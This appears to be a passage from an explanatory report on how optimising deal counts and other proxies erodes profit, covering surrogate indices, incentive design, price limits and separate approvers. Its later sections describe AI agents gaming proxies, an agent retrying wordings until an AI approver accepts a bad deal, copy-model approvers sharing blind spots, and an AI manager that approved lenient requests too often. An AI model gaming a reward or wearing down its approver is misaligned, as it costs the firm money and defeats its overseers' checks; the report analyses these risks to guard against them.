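predicted effect = sum of (effect on each sign × that sign's weight)

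Suppose past records show that annual profit per customer is $3 higher for each percentage-point increase in the share of customers who pay their first bill on time, and $20 higher for each additional employee who uses the software. A new discount brings in customers whose on-time payment rate is 4 points lower and who have 0.5 fewer users on average. The predicted effect on annual profit is −4 × $3 − 0.5 × $20, or −$22 per customer.

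This prediction depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The customers who get the discount must be comparable with those who don't. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** Once the early signs are known, whether a customer got the discount must tell the firm nothing more about the outcome. The example fails this condition, because a discount also reduces the price directly. The firm has to include the price among the signs.
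- **Comparability.** The signs must predict profit in the experiment as they did in the past records.

Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy can't be tested in this setting, because neither data set records both the change and the final outcome. They tested the method on a Californian job-training programme whose long-term results were already known. They built the index from three locations and used it to predict the programme's effect on employment in a fourth, Riverside. Six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the one measured directly over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller. This is encouraging for similar training programmes, but it doesn't show that the method works for sales.

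A hidden cause of both the early sign and the final outcome can also bias the index. Customers who urgently need a product may use it often and renew, so usage predicts renewal even if nagging customers to log in has no effect on renewal. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this makes the index overstate long-term effects. In the extreme case, called the *surrogate paradox*, the early sign improves while the final outcome gets worse.

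Another approach learns from past experiments instead of past customers. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, judge a proxy by how closely its measured effect in a test follows the true long-term effect:

proxy quality = correlation between the true effects / √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here the signal is the variance of the true effect on the proxy between experiments, and the noise is the variance of the random error in measuring it. Suppose early margin has a correlation of 0.9 with long-term profit and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8 in a small test. Its quality is 0.9/√(1 + 8) = 0.30. The close rate has a correlation of only 0.5, but with a ratio of 0.25 its quality is 0.45, so it is the better proxy. In a test 100 times as large, the noise shrinks by a factor of 100, and early margin becomes the better proxy, with a quality of 0.87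 compared with 0.50 for the close rate. A firm that runs small tests may therefore have good statistical reasons to choose the close rate, and should switch to margin when it can run larger ones.

Tripuraneni and colleagues' combined proxy had a quality of 0.30 on 307 past tests of a recommendation system, compared with 0.26 for the best single measure. Their method assumes that new experiments come from the same population as the old ones, and they acknowledge it may not work when conditions change quickly.

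### When the indicator becomes a target

That assumption is hard to maintain once people are trying to raise the indicator. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in buying. A misleading advertisement can attract more clicks without creating any interest, so clicks no longer predict sales as they did before. Adding a second indicator, such as time spent on the website, reduces the error but may not remove it.

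The same could happen with first payments. Suppose a software company finds that customers who pay on time usually stay, and starts rewarding salespeople for on-time payment. Salespeople can earn the reward by making the first bill $1. More customers then pay on time, but they are no more likely to stay, so a formula based on older customers will overestimate profits. The company can detect this only by taking deals that closed *after* the reward began, waiting long enough to see their actual profits, and comparing those with the prediction.

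*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concern from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One participant described "metric gaming", in which a platform might find that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, and then send a notification every seventh day. The participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, but named pricing experiments and aggressive attempts to raise revenue in games among the exceptions. Both are similar to choices a sales team makes. In one case at Facebook, users whose feeds had fewer quality controls were more active after a month but less active after two years.

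Firms also tend to stop tests that start badly. Sigerson and colleagues note that this leaves less long-term evidence about harmful changes than about helpful ones, so an indicator may have had little testing on the cases where a warning matters most.

Companies have had some success with these methods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with the effects after 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But the 63-day results supported only 79% of the launches that would have been made using the index, and using it would have left out 35% of the changes that those results supported. High overall agreement is easier to reach if many tests have no clear effect.

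*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix later chose a new proxy using 123 past tests. Judging a launch rule by the same data that picked the winners exaggerates its benefits, which is another form of the winner's curse. The researchers instead picked winners using some of the users in each test and measured the gains among the rest. They estimated that a new launch rule, which Netflix adopted, would have increased gains by more than 33%, although the statistical evidence was marginal.

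Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, studied 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found clear violations of surrogacy. Their method predicts an experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, using past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path. It was more accurate than simplified versions of the surrogate index, but it requires many long experiments, which few firms have.

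Errors in a surrogate index can be serious yet hard to notice. Chen tested one on an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. It was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time. A diagnostic test for such errors detected a problem in only 11% of the trials.

Chen recommends a method that corrects the predictions with the results that have already arrived. Suppose the customers with known results show an effect of −$10 each, while the formula predicts −$8 for those customers and −$6 for all customers. The simplest version adds the $2 difference between the two predictions to the known result, giving −$8. This works if the customers with known results are a random sample of all customers. They aren't in a firm that keeps loosening its terms, because the known results come mostly from the oldest deals, which closed on the best terms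 for the firm.

*PROXIMA* (2026) proposes auditing an existing proxy instead of building a better one, by scoring its reliability and looking for customer groups where it fails. This could reveal that closed deals still predict profit from established customers but not from new ones. The audit still requires final results for each group. The workshop participants concluded that nothing fully replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking a proxy.

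### Testing whether a system can refuse

A firm can catch some problems by testing a system before it makes any real deals. This matters because, according to the OCC's handbook, even a minor error in highly automated lending can affect many transactions. If every test case is a deal worth accepting, a system that accepts everything gets a perfect score, so the test should include cases in which the right answer is to refuse, as TERMS-Bench did with its impossible deals.

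Suppose a test has 800 cases in which a good deal earns $100 and 200 in which any deal loses $1,000. One agent closes all 800 good deals and 60 of the bad ones. Another closes 760 good deals and no bad ones. The first closes 86% of cases and earns $20,000, while the second closes 76% and earns $76,000. The firm should record both the bad deals an agent closes and the good deals it misses, because an agent that refuses everything also avoids every bad deal.

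Some test cases should require the agent to work out its price limit from costs, delivery charges and the risk of non-payment. GPT-4o-mini never broke a stated price limit but often lost money when it had to calculate one. Past deals with known outcomes make realistic test cases, though firms rarely know how the deals they refused would have turned out.

An agent with a perfect test score may still accept bad deals. If it refuses all 200 bad deals in a test, its true error rate on similar cases could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that faces 100,000 such cases a year would accept about 1,500 of them. The test also provides little evidence about kinds of bad deal that nobody thought to include, so the firm still has to watch results after launch.

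### Who receives the warning

A warning has little effect if it goes only to people whose pay or reputation depends on the deal count. In the doubling example, a sales director at the end of the fifth quarter could truthfully reply that every deal with a known result had made money. Because most deals have no result yet, the director can always make a reasonable case for waiting another quarter.

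Zillow's analysts complained to managers and to the team responsible for the add-ons, but their complaints had no effect. Wells Fargo's board said its managers had not given it an accurate picture of the sales violations. At the New England bank, risk managers warned about the volume bonus, and the bank acted on the warning. The route each warning took plausibly explains part of the difference, but three cases are too few to show this.

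It also matters who supplies the figures. The Indian loan officers rated the same applications as safer when they earned a volume bonus. Even an independent finance or risk team could therefore miss a problem if it receives only the sales team's estimates. It needs direct access to costs, repayments and the sample reviews.

A warning that deals and profit are diverging also has to come with an explanation. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop distrusted complicated indices because decision-makers wanted to know why a figure had moved. A fall in a composite score is easier to dismiss than a report that the last 100 loans added lost $19,200.

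## Limiting the damage

A firm that finds its latest deals are losing money can tighten its terms at once. But if it keeps the same target, its staff and software are still rewarded for loosening the terms. To keep them tight, the firm has to change the target or restrict what staff and software can do to reach it.

### Rewarding profit instead of deals

The most direct remedy is to score each deal by the profit it brings. A program that maximises the lamp shop's profit charges $70 and has no reason to cut the price further.

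Online advertisers, for example, use software to bid for space and can judge it by *conversions*, the actions they want from customers, usually sales. Google's Target CPA setting is designed to get as many conversions as possible at a chosen cost per conversion, while Target ROAS is designed to get as much conversion *value* as possible at a chosen return on advertising spending. Advertisers with a budget but no such target can also choose to maximise either conversions or their value, according to Google (2026).

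Suppose 100 clicks from bargain hunters lead to five sales with a profit of $20 each, and 100 clicks from business buyers lead to two sales with a profit of $100 each. A bargain hunter's click is then worth an average of $1 in profit, and a business buyer's is worth $2. Software that counts sales will still pay two and a half times as much for the bargain hunter's click, but it will pay twice as much for the business buyer's if it adds up profit instead.

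Weng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Transaction Value Optimization for Precise Marketing in FinTech Platforms*, tested both approaches on a Chinese investment platform owned by Tencent. Its software decides which type of mutual fund to promote to each customer, and customers choose how much to invest. Each test covered 10 million customers. The last column follows from the other two:

| Change tested | Purchases | Total invested | Average purchase |
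|---|---|---|---|
| Better matching by predicted chance of buying | +7% | −9% | −15% |
| Adding a prediction of the amount | +24% | +37% | +10% |
| Whole new system against the old one | +27% | +54% | +22% |

In the first test, the software attracted more buyers but brought in less money. Weng and colleagues suggest that some people were keen to buy a fund but invested little because they worried about the risk. The later results are less clear evidence for changing the target, because the new model also predicted more accurately who would buy. In addition, the tests measured the amount invested rather than the platform's profit.

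Google's *Experiment*, a marketing case study, describes a four-week test by the travel company Traveloka in Indonesia. The switch from Target CPA, which aims for a set cost per conversion, to Target ROAS, which aims for a set return on advertising spending, came with an 11% higher return and a 14% higher average booking value. However, the new campaign also used extra data from Traveloka, so the change of target may not explain all of the improvement.

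Value often means revenue, which can mislead too. A $500 booking that earns $10 in profit counts for more than a $200 booking that earns $40. Google lets advertisers supply profit margins instead, and Google (2024) announced a profit goal that uses the contents of each shopping cart and the cost of the goods. An advertiser would still have to account for the cost of returns and customer service.

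Even when profit is measured accurately, software can be rewarded for the wrong thing if it gets credit for sales that would have happened anyway. Suppose a sale earns $40 in profit. A regular customer has a 10% chance of buying without an advertisement and 11% with one, while a new visitor's chance rises from 1% to 4%. Showing the advertisement to the regular adds 40 cents of expected profit, and showing it to the visitor adds $1.20. Software that calculates value from only the chance of a sale after the advertisement would put the regular at $4.40 and the visitor at $1.60.

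*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) recommends bidding in proportion to how much an ad raises the chance of a sale. An advertising platform that earns a fee for each credited sale has little reason to do this, since it would collect 11 fees per 100 regulars and only 4 per 100 new visitors.

Frick, Belo and Telang (2023), in *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising*, studied this conflict in a field experiment with 208,538 consumers. The platform concentrated on people who were already likely to buy, but they found no evidence that advertisements worked better on these people. They estimate that the platform's bidding reduced the advertiser's profit. They propose letting the platform target only people on whom an advertisement is expected to pay for itself, which requires estimating how each person would respond.

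Profit also has drawbacks as a target for people, partly because it is noisy. A salesperson who earns the used-car dealer its usual average of $300 per car would appear, by chance alone, to lose money on about 23% of batches of 25 cars. Comparing each car with similar ones corrects for a fall in the whole market, but the dealer may then pay bonuses to salespeople who lost money, but less than others did.

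A manager can also use accounting choices to improve this year's reported profit, such as delaying a write-down on unsold homes or moving a cost to another department.

For software, the main problem is the delay between a click and its result. Google's *About Smart Bidding using value-based bidding for Search and Shopping* warns that value-based bidding may take several months to work well if no results arrive within seven days of a click.

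A firm can avoid the wait by basing the reward at closing on the profit it expects from the deal. The forecast has to come from someone with no stake in the deal and allow for adverse selection. A bonus based on the home-buying company's raw estimates would have rewarded profits the company never made.

### Holding back pay until the results arrive

Another option is to pay for deals now but hold back part of the money until the results are known. British banks must do this for *material risk takers*, the staff whose decisions can seriously affect the bank's risks. *PS21/25* (2025), a policy statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, requires banks to defer at least 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. For a £1 million bonus, the bank must hold back at least £468,000. It can reduce this sum if the banker's decisions turn out badly.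 It must also consider reducing the pay of more senior managers who were responsible, which matters because managers usually set the targets.

The PRA chose four years partly because its analysis found that 70% of bad outcomes were discovered within that time, but fewer than half within three years. However, banks can release deferred pay gradually. If the bank pays the £468,000 in four equal yearly payments, the banker has received £351,000 by the end of the third year, when most bad outcomes are still undiscovered. The bank then has to rely on *clawback*, recovering money it has already paid.

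Some senior managers previously had to wait up to seven years to receive their full bonuses, according to the PRA. With a longer wait, more bad outcomes appear before a bonus is paid, but the bonus is less attractive, and the regulators wanted British banks to compete better for staff. The PRA's analysis shows when bad outcomes appear, but not whether deferring bonuses makes bankers more careful.

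The rules probably cover few ordinary loan officers. Banks may exempt even a material risk taker from some of the rules if total pay is at most £660,000 and bonuses make up at most 33% of it. Firms generally don't have to defer a loan officer's commission, but they can choose to.

American clawback rules cover bonuses based on incorrect figures. Under a rule introduced by the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), companies listed on a stock exchange must have policies for recovering excess bonuses from current and former executives if the company later restates the figures behind them. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) explains that this applies whether the error came from a mistake or misconduct. But an executive who earned a bonus on revenue from homes that the company resold at a loss could keep the bonus, because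 the revenue figure was correct.

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to holding back a bonus is to finalize each deal's score only when the borrower repays or the home sells, and to let the agent learn only from final scores, although this makes learning much slower.

### Hard limits

A firm can also set price limits that rule out the worst deals, whatever target its agents are given. If ordinary software checks every offer and blocks any outside those limits, a customer can't persuade an agent to agree to a worse price.

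The lamp shop shows what a price floor can and can't do. Its lamps cost $40 each, and its program cares only about sales, so it always charges the lowest price the shop allows:

| Price floor | Lamps sold per 100 buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | −$4,000 |
| $40 | 60 | $0 |
| $50 | 50 | $500 |
| $60 | 40 | $800 |
| $70 | 30 | $900 |
| $80 | 20 | $800 |

A price floor set at cost prevents every loss, but the shop then sells 60 lamps for no profit. To earn the full $900, it has to set the floor at $70, which means it already knows its best price and doesn't need a program to find it. The shop also has to update the floor when costs change. If the cost of a lamp rises to $45 and the floor stays at $40, the shop loses $300 per 100 buyers.

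Limits work less well when the firm can only estimate what something is worth. If the home-buying company forbids any offer above its estimate, a program that maximises purchases will offer exactly the estimate. The company then loses an average of 0.6% per home to adverse selection. A limit on *realised* profit responds too slowly, as Zillow found with its 2% range.

Language models kept to stated limits fairly well in TERMS-Bench, but GPT-4o-mini often lost money when it had to work out the limit itself. The firm should therefore calculate and enforce the limit outside the model.

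An *exposure cap* limits how much a firm can have at stake in deals whose results it doesn't yet know. Suppose results take two quarters and a firm allows itself no more than 1,000 unfinished deals. If it unknowingly starts losing $200 on each one, it can lose about $200,000 before the first bad results appear. The firm that kept doubling its deals had no such cap and committed itself to a loss more than ten times as large. A cap also slows growth, because it limits even a firm with excellent deals to about 500 a quarter.

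Limits are also easier to enforce if refusing a deal carries no penalty. Under a quota, an agent is effectively penalized for turning down a bad deal, even if no rule forbids it, because it still has to find another. One solution is to score a refusal as zero and a loss-making deal as negative. If refusals earned a bonus instead, an agent could earn its reward by rejecting every deal.

### A separate approver

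Banks often have one person find borrowers and another approve the loans. Insurers do something similar when a broker brings in applications and an underwriter decides which to accept. The PRA describes a common arrangement with "three lines of defence": the business areas that take the risks, an independent risk management team, and internal auditors.

Whoever approves a deal needs information and incentives separate from those of the person or system closing it. At the New England bank, reviewing the loan officers' approvals did not prevent defaults from rising, but the risk managers who tracked defaults got the trial stopped.

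An approver can also be too strict. Suppose a repaid loan earns $600 and a default costs $6,000. A loan with a 5% chance of default has an expected profit of $270, but an approver who takes the blame for every default and gets no credit for repaid loans will want to refuse it. Judging approvers by the expected profit of every loan they accept or refuse avoids this.

If one AI model seeks deals and another approves them, the approver can check every deal and earns no commission. But the two models may make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of bad deals. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad deals get past both. If the approver is a copy of the model that seeks deals, it may miss 80% of the bad deals that the first model missed, so 8% of bad deals would get past both.

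Repeated attempts are another danger. Suppose the approver wrongly accepts 1% of the ways an agent could present a certain bad deal. An agent that tries 100 versions, each with an independent 1% chance, has a 63% chance of getting one through. Even if it doesn't intend to deceive, an agent that keeps whatever wording works is optimising against the approver's judgement, which has become a new proxy.

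A firm can reduce both risks by limiting resubmissions and giving the approver costs and customer data directly from company records. It can also use a different kind of model, or a plain calculation where that is enough. In Anthropic's Project Vend, an AI manager that supervised the shop's agent approved requests to treat customers leniently far more often than it refused them.

### Pairing the count with another measure

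Managers often try to correct a deal count by adding a second figure, such as average margin, and giving each a weight. Suppose the lamp shop scores its program on the number of lamps it sells per 100 buyers, n, plus k points for each dollar of margin per lamp, m. Since n + m = 60,

score = n + km = 60k + (1 − k)n

If k is below 1, every extra sale raises the score, so the program cuts the price as far as the shop allows. If k is above 1, every extra sale lowers the score, so the program charges $100 and sells nothing. If k is exactly 1, all prices score the same. No value of k leads the program to the best price, $70, because profit is the sales *multiplied* by the margin.

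Rewarding total profit as well as the number of deals closed works better. But this is equivalent to the lamp shop's reward per sale, so the lost profit quadruples each time the weight on sales doubles. A manager who wants faster growth can easily raise that weight.

A firm can avoid weights by maximising deals on the condition that they don't lose money overall. Goldenberg, Albert and colleagues (2020), in *Free Lunch! Retrospective Uplift Modeling for Dynamic Promotions Recommendation within ROI Constraints*, tested this at the travel site Booking.com. When the site offered every customer a free benefit for booking, bookings rose but the benefit cost more than it brought in. The researchers then used a model to choose who would get the offer:

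| Who got the offer | Share of the extra bookings kept | Profit per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | Negative |
| About 31% of customers, with a fixed cut-off | 66% | $0.36 |
| 47% of customers, with an adjustable cut-off | 74% | $0.24 |

Both selective versions turned a loss into a profit while keeping most of the extra bookings. But the adjustable version was designed to break even, so it also made the offer to less profitable customers. If the offer cost about the same for each customer who received it, the two versions made almost the same total profit (0.31 × 0.36 and 0.47 × 0.24 are both about 0.11). On this rough estimate, the adjustable version's additional bookings added almost no profit.

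*E-Commerce Promotions Personalization via Online Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Uplift Modeling* (Albert and Goldenberg, 2021) extended the method to choose among several promotions, or none, while limiting the promotions' total loss. The extended method stayed within the limit and achieved over 99.7% of the best possible increase in purchases.

Such a limit can protect more profit when it applies to each customer rather than to the total. Suppose a discount for families adds two bookings and earns $50, while a discount for students adds three bookings and loses $50. A rule against losses on any group allows only the family discount and leaves a $50 profit, while a rule against an overall loss allows both discounts and leaves no profit. Albert and Goldenberg prefer the overall limit because their aim is to increase purchases, but in this example a firm that wants profit should prefer the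 stricter rule.

The choice of second measure can also change whether a result looks good or bad. *Multi-channel Uplift Policy Learning* (2026) reports a 14-day test of a new way to allocate marketing spending across 300,000 items. Orders rose by 3.5% and the total value of sales fell by 2.6%, but the profit margin rose by 1.4 or 3.3 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). A firm that tracked orders and sales value would see a warning sign, but the same test would look like a success if the firm tracked margin instead of sales value.

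### Limiting the search

The last group of measures keeps the proxy unchanged but limits how strongly it is optimised. One is *early stopping*, which ends the search before the proxy reaches its maximum. The stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues tested was safe but gave up some of the true reward.

A simpler method is to check the real profit after each change and stop when it falls. If the lamp shop starts at $90 and cuts its price by $5 at a time, its profit per 100 buyers rises from $500 to $675, $800, $875 and then $900 at a price of $70, before falling to $875 at $65. The shop can then return to $70. But if it takes 90 days to learn the profit at each price, testing these six prices takes about 18 months. Ordinary variation in profit could also easily hide the $25 drop, and the shop would then keep cutting.

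A *distance penalty* subtracts points for moving away from behaviour the firm has already tested. Suppose the shop has tested a price of $75, and its program maximises

score = sales per 100 buyers − c × (price − 75)²

The program then charges 75 − 1/(2c) dollars. With c = 0.1 it charges $70 and earns $900, slightly more than the $875 at the tested price. With c = 0.02 it charges $50 and earns $500, and with c = 0.01 it charges $25 and loses $1,125. The penalty helps only if the firm sets it high enough, but a very high penalty prevents any improvement. It also applies only to the changes it measures, so an agent could keep the price at $75 and offer free delivery. In experiments on language models, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

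*Quantilisation* means choosing at random among the better options instead of taking the top one. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015, and *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) is a later study of systems that don't maximise. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition, which amounts to three steps:

1. Start from a base distribution of options, such as the offers that experienced salespeople make.
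2. Rank the options by the proxy and keep the top share, q.
3. Choose at random from that share.

Suppose the lamp shop's past prices are spread evenly between $60 and $90, and it ranks them by sales:

| Share kept | Possible prices | Average profit per 100 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60 to $90 | $800 |
| 50% | $60 to $75 | $875 |
| 10% | $60 to $63 | $827 |
| 1% | $60 to $60.30 | $803 |

A program that could choose any price would give the lamps away and lose $4,000. Quantilisation avoids this mainly because the shop has never charged less than $60. If past prices had ranged from $40 to $70, keeping the top 10% would earn only $87. The method therefore depends on a sensible starting point. It also gives up some of the gains from a good proxy, because it rarely picks the best option.

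*Embedded Agency* compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The firm doesn't have to know which options are bad. Picking at random from the top share q makes each option at most 1/q times as likely as it would be in a random pick from all the options. Suppose 2 of 1,000 past offers contained a disastrous mistake that made customers accept at once, so they rank highest. A maximiser always picks one of them. A quantiliser that keeps the top 10% picks one 2% of the time, and one that keeps the top 1% does so 20% of the time. Even at 2%, an agent would make about 20 disastrous offers in every 1,000.

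*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a similar agent, which chooses at random among all situations with a high enough observed reward. The agent does almost as well as possible if only a small fraction of situations have a false reward. According to the paper, randomising helps when those situations are the ones a maximiser would seek out, but would achieve nothing if they occurred at random.

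### Matching the measure to the failure

When a firm loses money by loosening its terms, changing the target is usually the best remedy, because the deal count leaves out the margin, which the firm often knows on the day of the deal. A price floor is a useful backup against mistakes, but it doesn't determine the best price.

Regressional failure and adverse selection require better estimates. The home-buying company has to lower its estimates to account for which owners accept its offers, and set its price limit from the corrected figures. An approver who sees only the original estimate will repeat the error.

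Distance penalties and quantilisation suit extremal failure well because it comes from moving beyond tested conditions. When the firm can't tell how far it can safely go, exposure caps help by limiting the loss while it waits for results.

To limit causal failure, a firm needs experiments that show which sales its actions caused. Without them, even a system that maximises profit may spend money on customers who would have bought anyway.

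Guarding against adversarial failure requires independent checks, such as an approver with separate information, and deferred pay for people who might otherwise leave before the losses appear. Quantilisation is a weak defence because a customer can keep asking for quotes until a low one comes up. *Embedded Agency* suggests that adversarial failure tends to appear last as optimisation grows stronger, and that adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over. A firm therefore needs these checks before it expands a system, even if a small trial found no manipulation.
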